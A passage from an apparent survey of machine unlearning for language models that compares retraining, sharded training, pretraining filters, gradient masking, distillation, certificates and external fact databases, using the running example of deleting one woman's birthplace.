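Some researchers doubt that changing a finished model can do more than slow a fact's return. They would decide what a model should lack before or during its training, and they measure every shortcut against a reference model retrained without the fact. Their best evidence comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, in which Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model had now unlearned Korean by Ren and colleagues' definition, which compares only answers.

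Lee and colleagues next trained both models on Korean text for 500 steps. The bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the reference learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and had also learned only by copying the reference, was about as slow as the reference. The two models trained to copy the reference behaved nearly the same before this training, so the difference in speed must come from their starting weights. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

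This is strong evidence against any method that adjusts a model until its answers look right. It is weaker evidence about methods that work on internal states, such as MCU. Removing the influence of half of a model's training data is also a very different task from removing one woman's birthplace.

### Retraining only part of the model

Full retraining meets the standard by construction but requires a whole training run. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, looked for a procedure that takes less compute and gives the same guarantee. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Their definition requires that training on everything and then deleting Ana's data gives exactly the same distribution of models as training without her data. They reject differential privacy as a substitute. It limits how much any one example can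 change a model, but any limit above zero allows her data some influence, and a limit of zero would stop the model learning anything.

Their method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the training data into S shards and independently trains a separate model on each. The system answers a question by taking a vote among the models or averaging their predictions. If the interview that mentions Ana's birthplace is in shard 7, the developer deletes the interview and retrains only model 7. The developer can also divide each shard into R slices, add them to the training one at a time, and save the weights before each addition. Retraining then starts from the weights saved just before the slice containing the interview was added.

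Suppose there are N = 1,000,000 documents in 20 shards. When K deletion requests arrive together, each for one randomly placed document, the expected number of documents to retrain on is

N · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

where the part in the outer brackets is the chance that a given shard contains at least one of the deleted documents.

| Documents deleted together | Documents to retrain on | Speed-up over full retraining |
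|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50,000 | 20 times |
| 10 | about 401,000 | 2.5 times |
| 60 | about 954,000 | 1.05 times |

Slicing multiplies the average amount of retraining for a single deletion by 2/3 + 1/(3R), where R is the number of slices. With 50 slices, the average falls from 50,000 documents to about 33,700, and no number of slices can reduce it by more than a third.

In tests by Bourtoule and colleagues, SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices handled 8 deletion requests on shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times faster, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and the share of images with the right class among the top five guesses fell by more than 19 points. The researchers attributed this loss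 to having too few examples of each class in each shard.

That is a bad sign for language models, because many facts appear only a few times in their training data. If a single document mentions Ana's birthplace, only one of the twenty models learns it, and the other nineteen outvote it. Averaging their probabilities hardly helps. If that one model gives "Cádiz" a probability of 0.9 and the rest give it 0.05, the average is about 0.09. A fact that appears in sixty documents will probably reach nearly every shard, so the ensemble may well state it correctly, but deleting it means retraining on almost all the data. SISA therefore saves retraining mainly for facts that the ensemble could barely state before deletion. If each of the twenty models is as large as the one they replace, every answer also takes twenty times as much computation.

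Accuracy fell less when Bourtoule and colleagues started from a model already trained on public data and used SISA only for the fine-tuning. With ten shards, it fell by about four points on a task with 100 image classes. In a language model, this approach would make the fine-tuning data deletable but leave the pretrained weights unchanged, and Ana's birthplace is likely to be in those weights.

Even a perfect version of SISA would delete documents, but Ana wants a fact deleted. If her cousin's blog also mentions Cádiz, a model retrained without the interview can still learn the fact from the blog. The retrained model is a reliable reference only if every document containing the fact was left out of its training data.

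### Leaving the text out

Filtering removes the documents before pretraining starts, and it needs only one model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and others on text from which a filter had removed material related to biological weapons.

The filter has two stages. A blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers, flags any document that contains at least two of its terms. A small classifier then reads the flagged documents and decides which to remove. The classifier added less than 1% to the training computation. O'Brien and colleagues used the blocklist alone for the first 500 billion tokens, where it removed 8.42% of documents. For the final 50 billion, they compared the blocklist alone, which removed 9.36% of documents,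 with the full filter, which removed 4.96%.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on the biology questions from WMDP. They found that a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, so they also used stricter versions, one of which hides the options and compares the probability of each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated subjects. They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of biology, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles internal states much as RMU does.

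One attack, which perturbed the models' internal states directly, did raise scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the version without options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models to guess better among the options, which seems a fair reading.

The drawbacks of filtering depend on how accurately the filter sorts documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this filter's classifier has 44% precision when it catches 98% of the hazardous text, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. The blocklist also misses hazardous documents, because one that describes a dangerous procedure in everyday words passes without further checks. A filter for Ana's birthplace would have both problems. Searching for "Ana Ruiz" would remove pages about other women with the same name and miss a blog post that says "my cousin the translator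 grew up in Cádiz".

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a 2024 post by a researcher who tests unlearning methods, raises two more doubts. A large model may be able to guess forbidden facts from the text that remains, and the developer has to get the filter right the first time, because experiments on small models are an imperfect guide. O'Brien and colleagues can't resolve either doubt with these models, which they trained only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the biology questions. They also tried adding documents with false biology to the training text, hoping a misinformed model would be harder to teach. They found no convincing benefit, and the filtered models' scores often rose.

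### Steering knowledge into weights that can be cut out

Shilov and colleagues try to make a method that tolerates a poor filter. Selective gradient masking is a version of an earlier technique called gradient routing, which steers chosen knowledge into a chosen part of the network. Before training, the developer sets aside a few attention heads and feed-forward units in every layer for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text with the unwanted label, it uses all its weights to make the prediction but updates only the reserved ones. For any weight matrix, the update becomes

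W_new = W_old − η · m ⊙ (e · xᵀ)

where the mask m is 1 for reserved weights and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. On text that the classifier confidently labels as safe, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to manage without them. All remaining text trains the whole model as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Masking's advantage over filtering comes from how it handles unwanted text that nobody labelled. A filter lets this text through, and the model learns from it. With masking, Shilov and colleagues found that such text still mostly updates the reserved weights, although nothing forces it to. Presumably the model already relies mainly on those weights for the subject, so they receive most of the correction. In a test with children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove,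 filtering failed quickly as the share of unlabelled Spanish grew, while masking declined more slowly. Masking did reduce the model's English ability more than filtering did.

Their more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, and the subject to remove was biology. At any given level of general knowledge, masking removed more biology than did filtering out biology articles alone, or filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well. Reaching the same level of general knowledge took 6% more computation. Shilov and colleagues then measured how much biology text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an ordinary model.

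| Method | Biology text needed to relearn (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU on a finished model | 13 |
| Filter for biology | 85 |
| Stricter filter | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 |

Masking thus matches the filtered models, which are the closest thing here to a retrained reference. The evidence comes from very small models, though. Leakage into the other weights shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but that is a short range from which to predict how a model a thousand times larger would behave.

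Masking and filtering also require the developer to know before training begins what is unwanted. That is realistic for virology. But Ana will probably write to the developer after the model is in use, and no one could have reserved weights for her birthplace, or for every other fact that somebody might later want removed.

### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh network

Distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions, can start after a deletion request arrives. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the third model started from random weights and learned to match its teacher without picking up hidden Korean. In practice there is no reference model to act as teacher, so they suppressed Korean in the original model with one of three ordinary unlearning methods, then trained a network with random weights to copy the result. The copies relearned Korean far more slowly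 than the models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

Copying a model into a random network costs a great deal of computation. A variant called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs) damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here θ represents the weights, N is random noise, β sets the noise level, and α sets the extent of the damage. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network is completely random. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus a little noise. The damaged network then learns to copy the unlearned model. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as hard to retrain as one trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering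 needs labels on all of it.

The method therefore reduces the need for labels much more than the need for computation. Nobody would use 60% of a training run's computation on Ana's request, but developers often distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones anyway, and Lee and colleagues sensibly propose unlearning before that step. The copy learns from the unlearned model's outputs, so if that model still gives "Cádiz" a slightly raised probability, the copy will learn to do the same. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU was the worst teacher. It left 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted skills and only 62% on the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method, and its copy was the least robust.

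### Why the weights cannot prove it

Suppose a developer claims to have retrained a model without Ana's data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that inspecting the weights cannot confirm this, because different data can lead to the same weights. Each training step usually follows the average gradient of a small batch of documents. If two documents push a weight by 3 and 5, the average is 4, and two other documents that push it by 2 and 6 give the same update.

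They extend the argument to training logs. A log lists the weights w_i before each step and the batch x_i used in it, and an auditor accepts it if

‖w_{i+1} − g(w_i, x_i)‖ ≤ ε

at every step, where g is the training rule and ε allows for rounding differences between machines. A dishonest developer keeps all the weights and replaces each batch that contains Ana's interview with another that gives nearly the same update. The forged log passes, and the model hasn't changed at all. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can only be defined by the procedure a developer follows, and that someone outside has to check that procedure.

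The argument assumes that the developer has the full log, that the auditor accepts any order and choice of batches, and that the replacements match closely enough to pass. Later work disputes how easily a developer could find such replacements. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that existing attacks don't match gradients closely enough and that an auditor can easily detect them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives bounds showing that data that could be used to forge a given step are rare, but the bounds cover only a single step. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two known forging methods. Its system uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data.

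These replies make forging the log look harder, but the point about the weights still holds, because a verifier who has only the final model has no training steps to check. That point is about data, though, and facts are a little different. If a model gives "Cádiz" a probability of 0.9 after Ana's full name, the link between them was almost certainly in its training data. So the weights can provide good evidence that a fact is present, but a low probability doesn't prove anything about what the developer did.

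### When the order of training matters

One problem with the retrained reference is that there may be more than one, because developers train in stages and the same data in a different order gives a different model. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study how this affects local methods, which use only gradients from the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term are both local.

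Their theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than examples. Two models train on the same two data sets in opposite orders, and each stage includes a penalty for moving far from the previous weights. Both models then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights at the start, the difference after t steps is

Δ_t = (I + M)^t · Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) · XᵀX

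where I is the identity matrix, X holds the k forget examples and η is the step size. Along any direction that the forget examples use, each step multiplies the gap by a number above 1. If that number is 1.1, a gap of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 in 50 steps. Two models that far apart can't both be close to a single reference, so a method that ignores the order of training must fail for at least one of them.

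For gradient ascent, comparing each model with its own reference, trained in the same order without the forget set, would help only in short runs, because the distance between the two references is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing.

Yu and colleagues can't prove the same for transformers, so they ran experiments on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each went through four fine-tuning stages, and the stage that taught it to refuse unsafe requests came first, second, third or last. They then made every model unlearn the refusals, which reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by amounts that differed by over 20% depending on the order. In a separate test with two phrasings of the same unwanted answer, unlearning one phrasing also suppressed the other in two of six training orders and left it intact in the other four.

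Unlearning was nearly always slowest when the model had only just learned the material. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first and by 2.9 when it had learned them last. This result is in tension with the expectation that fine-tuned facts are easier to delete than pretrained ones, but doesn't contradict it, because all four stages were fine-tuning and the target was a habit of refusing rather than a fact. It does suggest that benchmarks such as TOFU, where unlearning directly follows learning, may be harder in this one respect than real requests.

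The theorem does not cover methods that use retained data, such as gradient difference, RMU and the editing formulas that protect ordinary text. It also does not cover methods that prepare for deletion during training, such as SISA.

### Certificates and what they assume

Certified unlearning offers a proof that the unlearned model is close to a retrained one. The usual guarantee is that, for every set T of possible models,

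P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in T) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, this is the exact match that Bourtoule and colleagues demand. Small positive values allow a small difference.

One early method, which Bourtoule and colleagues discuss, takes a single Newton step, which changes the weights by an amount that depends on the slope and curvature of the loss. Suppose a model's single weight has learned the average of 2, 4 and 9, which is 5. To delete the 9, the method uses the squared error on the other two numbers. At 5, this error has a slope of 8 and a curvature of 4, so the weight moves to 5 − 8/4 = 3, the average of 2 and 4. For losses that aren't exactly quadratic, the step leaves a small error, which the method masks by adding random noise.

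A proof of this kind needs a loss with one minimum and a model that has reached it. A large network's loss has many minima, and training normally stops before reaching any of them. The full curvature matrix for 8 billion weights would also have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Bourtoule and colleagues note that for more complex models, the method relies on features from a network trained on public data, which the certificate doesn't cover, or from a network trained with differential privacy. Yu and colleagues list newer certified methods, including some for neural networks, but these need access to the retained data or its distribution, or they place conditions on the original training. Thudi and colleagues add that a certificate describes an algorithm, so someone still has to verify that the developer ran it.

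### A missing fact in the prompt

A model that was never taught a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* expects this problem to grow as models improve, because they will also be able to infer missing facts.

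How much this matters depends on the reason for deletion. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a dangerous paper to put in the prompt could simply read it, so the model may add little. Ana benefits less from deletion if the interview is still online and the model can search the web, although the developer's weights no longer contain her birthplace. O'Brien and colleagues see the same property as useful for models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company could train a model without the sensitive facts, keep those facts in a database, and give access only to users it trusts.

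## The view that facts belong outside the weights: records in a database

A company that keeps its sensitive facts in a database, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, can delete any of them immediately. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) would treat ordinary facts about people, places and works the same way, and pretrain the model so that its weights don't store them. Once facts are records, they write, "forgetting reduces to deleting entries". Deleting an entry changes no weights, so it takes almost no compute and can't damage the model's grammar or its answers about Tomás Vega. The developer also doesn't have to guess in advance which facts somebody will want removed. Filtering and masking require that guess, which is why they fail for Ana Ruiz.

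### Why adding retrieval leaves the weights as they were

Researchers were attaching outside stores to language models well before this, mainly to make them more accurate. kNN-LM (2020) saves passages from the training text together with the token that followed each one. To make a prediction, it finds the saved passages most similar to the current text and mixes their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

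p(y) = λ · p_store(y) + (1 − λ) · p_weights(y)

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), introduced in 2020, searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches in the prompt, which works with any already trained model. RETRO (2022) adds attention layers to the network to process retrieved passages, and trains the network with them from the start.

All three still train the weights on ordinary text with the ordinary loss, so the weights learn the facts as well. Suppose the weights alone give "Cádiz" a probability of 0.6, the store gives it 1, and λ is 0.25. The mixture gives 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. If someone deletes Ana's entry from the store and no similar passage points to Cádiz, the store's 0.25 drops to zero, but the weights still contribute 0.45. With RAG, if someone deletes the interview from the document collection, the model answers from its weights instead.

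SILO (2023) came closer to a solution by keeping legally risky documents out of pretraining and putting them in a store. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the LMLM paper, cites SILO as evidence that a model can do without such sources if its retrieval is good. But SILO separates whole documents, and somebody has to choose them beforehand, as with filtering.

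### Training a model to look facts up

A limited memory language model (LMLM) is designed to keep individual facts outside its weights. Zhao and colleagues define a fact as an entity, a relation and a value, the same three parts as a row in Ana's table. Their training discourages the model from memorising the value.

The first step is to mark the facts in the pretraining text. GPT-4o inserted lookups into 2,000 passages, each one naming an entity, a relation and the value to return. Because GPT-4o was given the whole passage, it sometimes wrote lookups that could not have been written from the preceding words alone. To filter these out, the researchers deliberately undertrained another model on the annotations and discarded the tenth of lookups that it predicted least well. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the remaining lookups and used it to annotate the full pretraining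 corpus, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The lookups it inserted also supplied the database's 54.6 million records.

After this step, the sentence "Ana Ruiz was born in Cádiz" contains a lookup just before the city:

| Piece of the marked text | Role | Counts towards the loss (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz was born in | original text | 1 |
| a marker that opens the lookup | signals that a fact is needed | 1 |
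| Ana Ruiz, place of birth | the query, with markers around its parts | 1 |
| Cádiz | the value the database returns | 0 |
| a marker that closes the lookup | added automatically | 0 |
| Cádiz | original text | 1 |

Pretraining then uses the ordinary next-token loss with a mask m that is 0 or 1 for each token:

L = −Σ m_t · log p(x_t | all earlier tokens)

Suppose a model that hasn't learned where Ana Ruiz was born gives "Cádiz" a probability of 0.05 after "Ana Ruiz was born in". In ordinary training, this token would add −log 0.05, or about 3.0, to the loss, and the gradient on its raw score would have a size of 0.95. In the marked text, the first "Cádiz" adds nothing to the loss because its m is 0. The second "Cádiz" counts, but it comes only a couple of tokens after the answer. A model that has learned to copy might give it a probability of 0.99, so the loss it adds and the size of the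 gradient would both be about 0.01. Training therefore mostly teaches the model when to look up a birthplace and how to repeat the answer. The weights could still learn some of the fact early in pretraining, before the model copies reliably.

The trained model generates text until it produces the opening marker, then writes the entity and the relation. A separate program converts this query into a vector and compares it with the vectors of the stored records. If the closest record has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, the program inserts that record's value into the text and the model continues from there. Otherwise, the program inserts the word "unknown". After someone deletes Ana's row, the model should get "unknown".

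### Accuracy with the database on and off

Zhao and colleagues trained four LMLMs from scratch, with 124 to 382 million parameters. For comparison, they trained four ordinary models of the same sizes on the same text, without lookups. They scored the models on the percentage of claims in their generated biographies that a trusted source supports (FactScore), on completing factual statements (T-REx), and on answering PopQA questions about obscure subjects.

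| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 382 million parameters | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| LMLM, same size | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Same LMLM, database off | 12.8 | 38.5 | not reported |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

With its database, the LMLM comes close to a model eighteen times its size on the first two tests and easily beats it on the third. It also predicts ordinary text better than its counterpart and does about as well on five tests of language understanding. However, models this small score only a few points above chance on those five tests.

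Zhao and colleagues take the drop when the database is off as evidence that the facts aren't in the weights. I am more cautious, because the drop from 31.9 to 12.8 mainly shows how much the database adds. The ordinary model is a better comparison for judging what the weights hold, and it scored only 14.0 with all its facts in its weights. In two of the four sizes, the LMLM scored higher than the ordinary model even with its database off. T-REx is more informative because the ordinary model does well on it. Without its database, the LMLM scores 13.5 points lower than the ordinary model there, but it still completes 38.5% of the statements, some of which a model could guess from the wording.

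They also tracked the loss on the returned values while fine-tuning on TOFU's fictitious authors. The loss fell quickly under ordinary training and stayed high under the masked loss. This is more direct evidence, but an LMLM is never trained to predict the returned values, so its loss on them might be high even if it could produce the fact in ordinary prose.

### Deleting records on TOFU

For the main deletion test, Zhao and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained chat model. They used a small set of annotated Wikipedia text to teach it to use lookups, then fine-tuned it with the masked loss on TOFU. GPT-4o had marked the facts in the benchmark's questions and answers, and the researchers assumed that the resulting database covered all of them. To make the model forget 10 of TOFU's fictitious authors, they deleted those authors' records.

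| Method | Forget quality (p-value) | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before unlearning | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.60 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 0.00 |
| RMU | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.58 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| LMLM built on Llama-3.2-1B | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| LMLM pretrained from scratch, 382 million parameters | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Both LMLMs pass the 0.05 threshold, and deleting the records did not lower their utility. NPO also passes, but its utility drops from 0.60 to 0.45. The p-values can't be used to rank the methods that pass. One reason is that Zhao and colleagues computed the LMLMs' probabilities on annotated answers without the returned values, and they warn that these probabilities aren't directly comparable with the other methods'.

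The result supports the claim that deleting a fact does no other damage to the model, which is close to guaranteed when no weights change. It is weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because pretraining could not have taught the model anything about invented authors, and the loss was masked on the marked facts from their first appearance in training. If Llama's weights already contain Ana's birthplace from its original pretraining, adding a database afterwards and deleting her row would not remove it from the weights.

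Records also make it easier to change a fact consistently. If someone corrects Ana's birthplace to Lugo, a model that looks up her birthplace and then that city's province should get both right. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 1,000 multi-step questions about altered facts from MQuAKE-Remastered. A 382-million-parameter LMLM answered 69.6% correctly. The better of two earlier editing methods, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 61.8%. Zhao and colleagues describe the LMLM's score as an upper bound because the benchmark supplied a perfect database.

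### Queries without words

An LMLM writes each query in words, so a slightly wrong relation name can make it miss the record. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the written query. The model produces only the opening marker, and the program uses the network's internal state at that marker as the query vector. The program then finds the closest stored vector and inserts the text stored with it, which can be any phrase from the corpus. Forming a query takes 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 28.6 for a version of the model that writes out a question.

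The network has to learn to make useful query vectors, so every marked fact in the training text comes with a question, such as "Where was Ana Ruiz born?" The same network turns the question into a vector q, and training pulls it towards the vector f at the marker in Ana's sentence:

loss = −log( exp(f · q / τ) / Σ_k exp(f · q_k / τ) )

The sum runs over all the questions in the batch, and τ is 0.07. If f · q is 0.8 and the only other question scores 0.6, the fraction is 0.95 and the loss is small. With τ = 1, the fraction would be only 0.55, so the small τ amplifies modest differences in similarity. Feldman and colleagues add a matching term for finding the right marker from a question, average the two, and add a quarter of the result to the masked next-token loss.

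They trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters on Wikipedia, and another with 360 million on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages, with some Wikipedia mixed in near the end. They also rebuilt the original LMLM with better annotations for comparison. These are the scores of the larger models trained on Wikipedia, where TriviaQA and SimpleQA are two more collections of factual questions:

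| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| LMLM, rebuilt | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, retrieval off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Feldman and colleagues turned retrieval off by making the lookup markers practically impossible to generate, which forced the model to continue in plain text. They conclude from the drop in scores that facts have moved out of the weights. The results for the model trained on web pages support this better than those in the table, because its ordinary counterpart had learned more. Without retrieval, the web-trained model scored 9.2 on TriviaQA and 33.3 on T-REx, while its counterpart scored 18.6 and 50.5.

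FactScore again gives the opposite result. Without retrieval, both of these Co-LMLMs wrote more accurate biographies than the ordinary models, perhaps because they made vaguer claims or because their weights hold more than the short questions reveal. Blocking the markers also puts the model in a situation it never met in training, because it can't stop and look something up where it has learned to do so. That disruption could partly explain low scores.

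On TOFU, Feldman and colleagues added the fictitious authors to the database, fine-tuned the web-trained Co-LMLM on the questions, and deleted the entries for 5% of the authors. Co-LMLM passed the 0.05 threshold with no loss of utility. NPO reduced the utility of an ordinary model, SmolLM2-360M, and badly damaged its answers about the remaining authors. The two models' absolute scores are hard to compare because SmolLM2-360M has the same architecture but far more pretraining, but the damage from NPO is clear when SmolLM2-360M is compared with its own starting point.

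### What the annotation leaves in the text

A fact stays out of the weights only if the annotator marks it. Zhao and colleagues' format covers facts with an entity, a relation and a short value, such as a person's birthplace, and they say that extending it to other kinds of knowledge remains a challenge. The format doesn't suit the steps of a laboratory procedure, so it would be little help to a developer who wants a model without dangerous knowledge of virology.

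Co-LMLM can mark any phrase, but its instructions tell the annotator to skip dictionary definitions, minor details and anything an educated adult would know, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The annotator does mark Gettysburg's date, because someone might search for it. The model learns the unmarked facts through the ordinary loss, so nobody can delete them by removing a row. That seems a sensible compromise, since a model needs some general knowledge to understand a question, and few people will ask a developer to delete common knowledge.

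Feldman and colleagues tested their annotator on the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles. They had Claude Opus 5 judge the annotations and read several of the documents themselves. The annotator found 704 of the 723 facts, or 97.4%. That rate is high for a single mention, but the annotator has to catch every mention of a fact. If misses were independent, a fact mentioned in 10 documents would have a 23% chance of being missed at least once, and a fact in 60 documents a 79% chance. One or two unmarked mentions probably teach a model little, given how many repetitions Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed, but a frequently repeated fact could be missed often enough for the model to learn it.

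Word order also causes a problem. Zhao and colleagues instruct the annotator to place a lookup only after both the entity and the relation have appeared. In "Cádiz is the birthplace of the translator Ana Ruiz", the city comes first, so the annotator can't put a lookup for Ana's birthplace before it. It might instead create a record for Cádiz with Ana as the value. Anyone deleting her birthplace would have to find that record too.

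Marking every possible fact may not be worthwhile. When Zhao and colleagues moved facts out of the weights, starting with those a lookup helped most, FactScore rose from 10.1 with none moved to 26.1 with half moved, but only to 30.6 with all moved. The last facts in that order include some that a model could guess even if someone had deleted them, such as that Kagoshima District is in Kagoshima Prefecture.

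### Finding the right record

Most of Co-LMLM's mistakes come from the lookup. In a sample of 100 PopQA questions, the web-trained model got 45 wrong. It retrieved the wrong text in 32 of those, never looked up the answer in 12, and retrieved the answer but failed to use it in one. For example, when asked who wrote *Rage*, it retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the question was about a different book. Forcing a lookup before every answer helped overall, correcting 101 PopQA answers and making 63 correct ones wrong.

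A lookup that is too tolerant also causes problems for deletion. Lucía Ruiz was born in Cádiz too, so if her record is the closest one left after someone deletes Ana's, the program may still return "Cádiz". Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, found that deleted answers survived mostly through neighbouring records and hardly ever through the weights. Zhao and colleagues also tried a stricter method that lets the model write only queries that exist in the database, but it cut the larger model's FactScore from 31.9 to 23.5.

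The two designs also behave differently when no record is close enough. The original LMLM usually gets the word "unknown", although it was never trained to respond to that. Co-LMLM returns to ordinary text generation and answers from its weights, which helps with common knowledge that nobody put in the database. After a deletion, however, it may also output whatever its weights still hold about Ana.

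Co-LMLM's records are also harder to find and read. An LMLM record contains Ana's name, the relation and the city, so a person can search for it. A Co-LMLM entry has a vector as its key and perhaps only "Cádiz" as its value, so a reader can't see whose birthplace it is. Each entry links to its source document, which is probably how someone would find Ana's. The Wikipedia database has about 240 million entries, one for each marked phrase, so her birthplace could appear in several, and all of them would have to be deleted.

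### The price, and the scale so far

Deleting a fact takes little computation because the developer has already done the work of annotating the corpus and training on it. For the 382-million-parameter LMLM, annotating the corpus took 1.5 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of that size. Training on the longer, annotated text took 1.7 times as much, and generating each token took 2.2 times as long. Annotation would be a smaller share of the total for a larger model, because the computation it requires depends on the amount of text and the size of the annotator. Tables of learned vectors inside the network need no annotation, but none of their rows was written to hold a single known fact.

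No published LMLM is close to the size of the models people use. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention has about 22 times the parameters of the largest Co-LMLM and 167 times the training text. Feldman and colleagues' largest database has 2.2 billion entries, and at the same density of facts, 167 times as much training text would produce more than 300 billion. Even with the strongest compression they used, which I take to be 96 bytes per vector, the keys alone would fill about 30 terabytes.

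Developers would also have to fine-tune such a model before releasing it as a chatbot. In Co-LMLM, the keys are internal states of the network, so fine-tuning can shift the queries away from the stored keys. Feldman and colleagues list adapting the database after fine-tuning as an open problem. Developers could rebuild the keys by running the fine-tuned model over the whole corpus, but they would have to leave out every entry that somebody had already asked to delete.

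## The view that facts belong outside the weights: addressed rows inside the network

A developer can avoid the annotation and the separate queries by putting the table inside the network, as a large set of vectors that certain layers read while they process each token. People can't read these rows as they could read a record, but every row has an address, and in some designs the words of the text alone determine it. Li (2026) argues in *User as Engram* that it is better to store one person's facts in such a table than in the shared weights, because a developer can write a fact at its address without changing anything else. To delete the fact, the developer would only have to restore the old contents.

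The argument is good for rows that somebody wrote on purpose but much weaker for rows that a model learned in pretraining. Pretraining fills the whole table before anyone writes to it.

### Memory layers

The feed-forward layers that Geva and colleagues studied compare their input with every key, and a typical input activates at least 10% of the values. A memory layer also has keys and values, but it has far more of them and reads only a few. Given an internal state x, it computes a query vector q, finds the k keys that match q best, and returns

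y = Σ s_i · v_i

The sum runs over those k rows. Each v_i is a value row, and the weights s_i are the match scores, rescaled to add up to 1.

Comparing q with a million keys at every token would be too slow. Lample and colleagues solved this in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) by building each key from two halves. With 1,000 first halves and 1,000 second halves, the layer has a million keys. It splits q in the same way and compares each half of q with the 1,000 corresponding key halves, so it makes 2,000 short comparisons instead of a million long ones. A key's score is the sum of the scores of its halves. If k is 32, the layer keeps the 32 best first halves and the 32 best second halves, then picks the 32 best rows from their 1,024 combinations. These are the 32 best rows overall, because a row whose first half ranked 33rd, for example, would score lower than the 32 rows that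 combine the same second half with a better first half.

When such a model trains on Ana's sentence, each token changes only 32 of the million value rows in that layer. These updates are far more selective than those to a feed-forward layer, but a developer still doesn't know where to look for her birthplace. The address depends on x, which depends on the backbone and all the earlier text. The model may read different rows for "Ana Ruiz was born in" and "The birthplace of Ana Ruiz is", and a developer can find them only by running the model on every phrasing. Fine-tuning the backbone can also change which rows the model reads for a phrase, much as it can shift Co-LMLM's queries away from its stored keys.

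### Engram takes the address from the text

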